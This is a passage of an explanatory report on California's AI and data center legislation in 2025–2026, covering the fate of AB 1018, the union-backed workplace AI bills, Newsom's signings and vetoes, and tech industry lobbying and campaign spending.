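The Assembly had passed the bill 50-16 in June. The union SEIU California and the advocacy group TechEquity Action sponsored it, and nearly 60 organizations supported it. Johnson counted more than 70 opponents in a September story that LAist republished as *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*. The Senate's list of opponents has more than 80 entries, including at least one duplicate. It includes banks, insurers, staffing agencies, the College Board and a dozen local chambers of commerce. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had all lobbied against AB 2930, are not on the list, but TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the American Innovators Network and the Connected Commerce Council are.

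TechNet ran video ads claiming that the bill would stifle job growth and raise costs. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the costs would reach "well beyond" California. Such predictions are hard to test. Hospitals and courts, which are not technology companies protecting a product, raised more specific objections.

Kaiser Permanente, a coalition of hospitals and the medical software company Epic Systems argued that the bill would harm patient care and force developers to pay outside auditors. The University of California's health system estimated its own costs at $42 million initially and $24 million a year after that. The health care groups explained the practical problem best a year later, in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 1018* (2026). The bill required notice before a clinician completes a decision that software has "facilitated." But doctors and nurses constantly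 combine test results, risk scores and automated alerts with their own judgment, so there is often no moment between the software's contribution and the clinician's decision when notice could be given.

The Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, wanted lawmakers to exempt the courts and the developers who supply them. Its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025) warned that defendants would spend longer in jail without the risk scores that judges use when deciding whom to release before trial. Many of these tools come from universities, nonprofits or other governments, which have little financial reason to meet California's requirements. State law also requires courts to consider one such tool when sentencing sex offenders and to offer another that reduces traffic fines for low-income drivers. The bill could therefore have prevented courts from getting software that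 the law requires them to use.

The council's cost estimate, $200 million to $300 million a year, deserves less confidence because state agencies could not agree on what the bill covered. The Department of Technology had concluded in May 2025, as Johnson reported, that no state agency used high-risk automated systems. The corrections department told the Senate that it used no automated decision systems, then listed several programs it uses to score prisoners' risk. The State Water Board feared the definition might include Excel workbooks.

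Bauer-Kahan had already removed a right to opt out of automated decisions and, on September 5, exempted most generative AI, a change Johnson noted could spare the major AI companies. The opposition continued despite these concessions, probably because most of the groups on the list represent organizations that use decision software rather than companies that build chatbots.

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan made AB 1018 a two-year bill on September 12, in the last hours of the session. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) called this a "pause" for talks with opponents and the governor's office. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the industry's concerns had "helped scuttle" the bill. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity told Johnson that more lobbyists had tried to kill AB 1018 that week than any previous AI bill. Gordon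 has a stake in that claim, but she also thought that the bill could have passed and that its backers stopped to work with Newsom. If so, the immediate obstacle was the risk of a veto, and the lobbying mattered mainly for its effect on the governor.

The bill returned on August 21, 2026, ten days before the session ended, with most of its requirements for developers removed. The Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) lists the cuts. Bauer-Kahan amended the bill again on August 28, and GovBuddy's *AB 1018* reproduces that final text.

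| | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly assessment by the developer | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | From 2030 | Not required |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a general website notice is enough |
| Explanation and appeal | After any covered decision | Only after an adverse outcome, such as a denial |
| Criminal justice decisions | Covered | Not on the list |

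A year earlier, Bauer-Kahan's office had said AB 1018 would fight discrimination by requiring companies to test their systems for bias. The final version required no such tests, so people turned down for a job or an apartment would have had to find any bias themselves. They would still have learned that software played a part in the decision. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who audits algorithms, had told Johnson that nobody can contest a decision without knowing that.

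The amendments addressed many of the objections. The new text explicitly excluded spreadsheets, and it probably no longer covered the courts' pretrial tools, because criminal justice was not on its list. It relaxed the notice requirement that hospitals had complained about, although they would still have had to work out which of their tools "facilitate" decisions. The Orange County council called the changes "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill.

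The California Chamber of Commerce did too. According to CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2026), it mainly still wanted the bill to cover only high-risk tools that replace human decision-makers, not those that assist them. The privacy agency had accepted much the same limit in 2025. The limit would have weakened the bill in the same way, because an employer could avoid the law by having a manager approve whatever the software recommended. The Chamber also wanted to remove the notice and appeal rights, which were most of what remained in the bill. It pointed to Colorado, which passed a similar law in 2024 and then replaced it with a much weaker one. By this point there was little room for compromise, because a version that satisfied the Chamber would have given most people affected by these systems no new rights.

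The full Senate never voted on the bill. FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* shows it ready for a floor vote on August 30, the last entry in its history. It then missed the end-of-session deadline and died, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan, D-San Ramon)*. Four senators had voted against it in committee in 2025, but without a floor vote, most other senators never had to take a recorded position. Anyone who wants to revive the proposal must introduce a new bill.

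## 2026: union pressure on Newsom, data center lobbying and what became law

SB 7 was the main AI bill that California unions backed in 2025. State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Stockton Democrat, wrote it to stop employers from leaving decisions about workers to software. It resembled AB 1018, the discrimination bill that stalled in September, but covered only the workplace. LAist's *Three bills would protect California workers from AI management*, a CalMatters story from August 2025, describes the bill as it stood that month. Employers would have had to give workers 30 days' notice before using AI to help decide pay, hiring, promotion or firing, and workers could have appealed. The bill would also have barred employers from making predictions about a worker's immigration status, ancestry, health or psychological state.

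Business groups objected mainly to the bill's cost, and the California Chamber of Commerce particularly disliked the appeals process. Peter Leroe-Muñoz of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group said audits, training, record-keeping and possible lawsuits would become "a drag on innovation." Legislative staff estimated that enforcing the bill against private employers would cost the state $600,000 or more. They could not estimate the cost to state agencies because the state does not know how many such systems it uses. UC Irvine law professor Veena Dubal replied that algorithms already affect what people earn and that taxpayers bear the cost.

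McNerney said he would remove the appeals process to make the bill cheaper. Newsom vetoed it anyway in October 2025, telling lawmakers to wait to see how the privacy agency's new rules worked.

### The unions' campaign

On February 4, 2026, union leaders said at a press conference in Sacramento that Newsom had to regulate AI at work if he wanted to be president. San Jose Inside reprinted Johnson's report on the event as *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI*. Liz Shuler, president of the national union federation AFL-CIO, appeared with Lorena Gonzalez, who heads its California branch, and the leaders of four other state federations, including one from Iowa, traditionally an early state in presidential primaries. Gonzalez warned that union members would not have "a lot of motivation to walk precincts" for a candidate who ignored what was taking their jobs. Her federation planned to sponsor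 or support two dozen AI bills that year.

Johnson also reported why Newsom might resist. The state faced a projected $18 billion deficit and increasingly relied on AI for tax revenue. Julie Salley, a consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, told a group of students that she "wouldn't want to be the governor who caused a recession," especially before a run for federal office. That concern could lead a governor to veto AI bills even without lobbying.

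Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, rejected the unions' premise, writing that no governor had done more to regulate AI "in a way that protects workers without killing jobs or innovation." His office did not answer Gonzalez's charge that Newsom had failed to address what was coming.

McNerney's new bill, SB 947, again barred employers from making decisions about workers based solely on an AI prediction. It no longer required them to notify workers before using AI to decide on discipline or firing, a change Johnson called a nod to Newsom. The bill did not address Newsom's wish to see first how the privacy agency's rules worked in practice. Compliance with those rules was not due until 2027, so he could still learn little from them when SB 947 reached his desk.

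### What technology companies spent in 2025

AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*. The total includes lobbying, which means paying people to persuade officials about bills and rules, and campaign contributions, which help elect candidates or fund political committees. Companies also make "behested payments," donations to nonprofits at an official's request.

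| Company | Lobbying | Campaign contributions | Behested payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $4.6 million | Over $25 million | $1,245,000 |
| Google | Over $3.5 million | $5 million | $10,000 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $300,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic | Over $200,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Coinbase (cryptocurrency) | $200,000 | $155,000 | $95,000 |
| OpenAI | Over $155,000 | Not given | Not given |

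The table lists about $9 million in lobbying and about $30 million in campaign contributions. Most of the campaign money came from Meta. The two amounts already add up to about $39 million, so the $39 million count probably leaves out Amazon, which spent more than $1.7 million on lobbying in the state that year.

The oil and gas industry spent about the same total, according to CalMatters, but split it in nearly the opposite way, with almost $34 million for lobbying and $5.3 million for campaigns. Technology companies were spending far more to influence who would hold office after the 2026 elections. In July 2025, Meta moved $20 million into a new committee to support candidates who favor fewer AI regulations. Meta and Google also gave $5 million each to another committee, California Leads, which had more than $9.5 million left at the end of the year.

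The political committees kept growing in 2026. San Jose Inside reported that in early February Meta put $65 million into committees supporting pro-AI candidates, and that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had also set up committees. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, who wrote the browser privacy bill that Google campaigned against, said the money could become "deeply entrenched" with current officeholders within one to three years. Catherine Bracy, founder of TechEquity, argued that such funds have "a chilling effect" even on legislators who receive nothing, because they fear a company will spend against them. Her claim is plausible, but contribution records cannot confirm it. Campaign consultant Jim Ross said $39 million was "not a huge amount" in statewide politics.

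The AI developers themselves still spent little on lobbying. Anthropic spent $200,000 in its first reported lobbying in California, and OpenAI spent only slightly more than the nearly $140,000 it spent in 2024, its first year of lobbying there. Meta spent $4.6 million, its highest total since it began lobbying the state in 2010.

TechEquity, which wants more AI regulation, spent nearly $200,000 on state issue advocacy, about as much as Anthropic spent on lobbying. But TechEquity is a small part of the side that favors regulation. The state labor federation gave legislators more than $2.1 million in donations in 2024, according to LAist. That is far less than Meta's contributions but considerably more than the AI developers spent on lobbying.

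CalMatters put Google's 2025 lobbying spending at nearly $700,000 in a September story and at more than $3.5 million in its annual count. The smaller figure probably covers only the first half of the year, because the latest quarterly report due before the September story covered April to June. If so, Google spent about $2.8 million from July to December, roughly four times as much as in the first half.

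Those months included the final votes on SB 53 and the browser privacy bill, but the filings do not show whether the extra money went toward either. In 2024, most of a similar surge went to trade groups fighting a levy to fund news. CalMatters describes the $3.5 million as lobbying related to "technology budget funding and generative artificial intelligence," but the total covers all of Google's lobbying, not just its spending on AI bills.

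### The data center bills

Industry had easily fended off most regulation of data centers in 2025. Of four bills to regulate them, two died in the Legislature, including one that would have made their electricity use public, according to a CalMatters story carried by LAist. State Senator Steve Padilla's SB 57 originally set special electricity rates so that other customers would not pay for grid upgrades that data centers need. That provision was removed after PG&E, the Data Center Coalition, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechNet opposed it, Bisnow reported. The law that Newsom signed only requires state regulators to study the effects of data centers' electricity use.

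The same groups lobbied against AB 93, which would have made data centers disclose their water use, and Newsom vetoed it. Ortiz and Johnson summarize his reason as a concern that regulation could stifle AI's growth. KQED's *Newsom Signs New Restrictions on Data Center Development* describes his reason more mildly, saying he wanted to understand the effects on businesses and consumers first.

By August 2026, seven new bills were close to passing. Katherine Ortiz and Johnson examined lobbying reports for the first half of the year and wrote that companies were "flooding Sacramento with cash" in the hope of stopping or weakening them. The individual figures support this less well than the wording suggests:

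- Amazon spent more than $500,000, but on 33 pieces of legislation, including bills on antitrust and AI.
- The Silicon Valley Leadership Group spent more than $100,000 and was on course for its highest annual total since 2005.
- Anthropic spent nearly $90,000.
- The Data Center Coalition spent roughly $60,000 and opposed nearly every bill that would regulate data centers.

These four totals add up to about $750,000, which covers everything the groups lobbied on. PG&E spent much more, but it said very little of that concerned data centers. The Data Center Coalition's total is the smallest, but it is the easiest to connect to the bills because data centers are the group's whole business.

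Anthropic may not have tried to defeat the bills, and the filings do not show whether it did. It paid a lobbyist to work on data center legislation, but a spokesperson told the reporters that the company did not support or oppose any specific bill in California. Both can be true, since a lobbyist can ask for changes or explain a company's needs without taking a formal position. Amazon did not respond to the reporters.

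The filings do not show Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI lobbying directly on data centers in that session. Matthew Freedman of The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, alleged that trade groups lobbied on their behalf. He named the Data Center Coalition, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the California Chamber of Commerce, which he said "serve as a mouthpiece for the tech industry." The coalition's members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their membership shows that they support the group, but not that they directed its work on these bills. The evidence was stronger in the browser privacy fight, where Google emailed businesses asking them to sign a petition.

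Utilities had a different interest because, as Freedman explained, new data centers let them expand the grid, and under existing rules all customers share the cost of new transmission lines. Three of the bills, SB 886, SB 1168 and AB 2383, shifted costs toward data center operators. Another three, AB 1577, AB 2469 and AB 2619, required disclosures or estimates of water use. SB 887 required environmental reviews for all data center projects, but offered faster approval to those that met standards for saving water and energy.

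Industry groups argued that the package unfairly singled out data centers and would discourage companies from building in California, according to Miller's *Calif. legislature sends data center bills to governor* (2026). Newsom signed all seven bills on September 21. Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026), which draws on the governor's announcement, says developers must pay for the grid and water upgrades their projects need. They must also tell local governments and water suppliers how much water they expect to use, a requirement much like the one Newsom vetoed a year earlier.

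Public opinion is the most likely reason for the reversal. A Gallup poll in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centers in their communities. Voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, permanently banned data centers, and hundreds of cities considered or passed bans. Assemblymember Diane Papan, who wrote two of the bills, told Ortiz and Johnson that "we are in a totally different environment this year."

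Industry had not lost on every proposal, however: the bill for a special data center utility rate had already died in May.

### The union bills

Newsom announced his decisions on most of the unions' AI bills on September 30, his last day to act. Johnson revised his story as the decisions became known. An early version survives as Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), which counts nine bills on the unions' list and treats two health care bills as undecided. Johnson's later update, *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026), counted eight bills and reported a union's statement that Newsom had vetoed one. By October 1, Johnson had changed the headline to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026), again counted nine bills, and reported that the unions had won seven.

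Newsom vetoed both health care bills. *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026), a guide for therapists from The Professions Cloud, confirms the veto of SB 903. The other vetoed bill must be AB 2575, since Johnson writes in his final version that the two vetoed bills would have protected health care workers.

| Bill | Main provision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | No firing or discipline based solely on automated systems | Signed |
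| SB 951 | Layoff notices must include information about AI's role | Signed |
| AB 1331 | No surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms | Signed |
| AB 1883 | No AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects brain data | Signed |
| AB 1979 | Health professionals, not AI, make decisions about patient care | Signed |
| AB 1609 | Customers can reach a human representative within 15 minutes | Signed |
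| SB 903 | No replacing mental health workers with AI | Vetoed |
| AB 2575 | No retaliation against health workers who reject AI recommendations | Vetoed |

The signed bills in the table also appear in an announcement by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). AB 1609 almost certainly belongs on Johnson's list, because its sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, is one of the unions he names. The remaining win may be a bill from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which he also names.

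The unions' seven wins out of nine overstate how much of their agenda they achieved, because the list includes only bills that reached the governor. Some of those bills had also been weakened considerably. SB 947 lost an appeals process, workers' right to sue to force an employer to comply, and its coverage of contractors, according to Lost Coast Outpost. McNerney had already offered to drop the appeals process from SB 7, so employers got that concession in both years. "It should be a stronger bill," Gonzalez said.

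Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the remaining rules require an employer that relies mainly on software to fire or discipline someone to have a person corroborate the decision with other relevant information. This is more demanding than having a manager approve whatever the software recommends. But a worker who suspects that nobody checked doesn't get the notice that SB 7 would have required or the appeal that McNerney gave up.

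SB 951 is also narrower than what the unions wanted, which was for employers to give advance notice when they planned to replace jobs with AI. The law adds information to notices that employers already had to give before large layoffs, relocations or closures, and only if automation wholly or substantially caused the job losses. The Chamber of Commerce still opposed both SB 947 and SB 951, citing compliance costs and possible penalties.

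The health care vetoes also weaken AB 1979. That law gives clinicians the final say over patient care, but the vetoed AB 2575 would have protected them from employers who punished them for exercising that authority. Existing employment law may help some of them. Gonzalez named health care as an area where the unions still had work to do.

In the California Federation of Labor Unions' announcement, Shuler said opponents had spent millions of dollars on "a massive corporate lobbying campaign" against the bills. The Chamber is on record opposing them, but lobbying reports cannot confirm the amount.

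It is also hard to tell how much the unions' threat influenced Newsom. In 2026, after unions made their support conditional on his signing, he approved legislation similar to what he had vetoed in 2025. Johnson wrote that the signatures might improve Newsom's chances in an expected presidential run. But SB 947's requirements for employers were lighter than SB 7's, and public concern about AI had grown. Newsom also signed AI bills outside the unions' list that month, including more than a dozen to protect children from technology and two to increase monitoring of AI models.

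The unions have not yet endorsed Newsom in return. An AFL-CIO spokesperson told Johnson it was too soon to discuss an endorsement. Newsom would not give a date for deciding whether to run, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. He left open the possibility of calling a special session on AI before he leaves office in January 2027.
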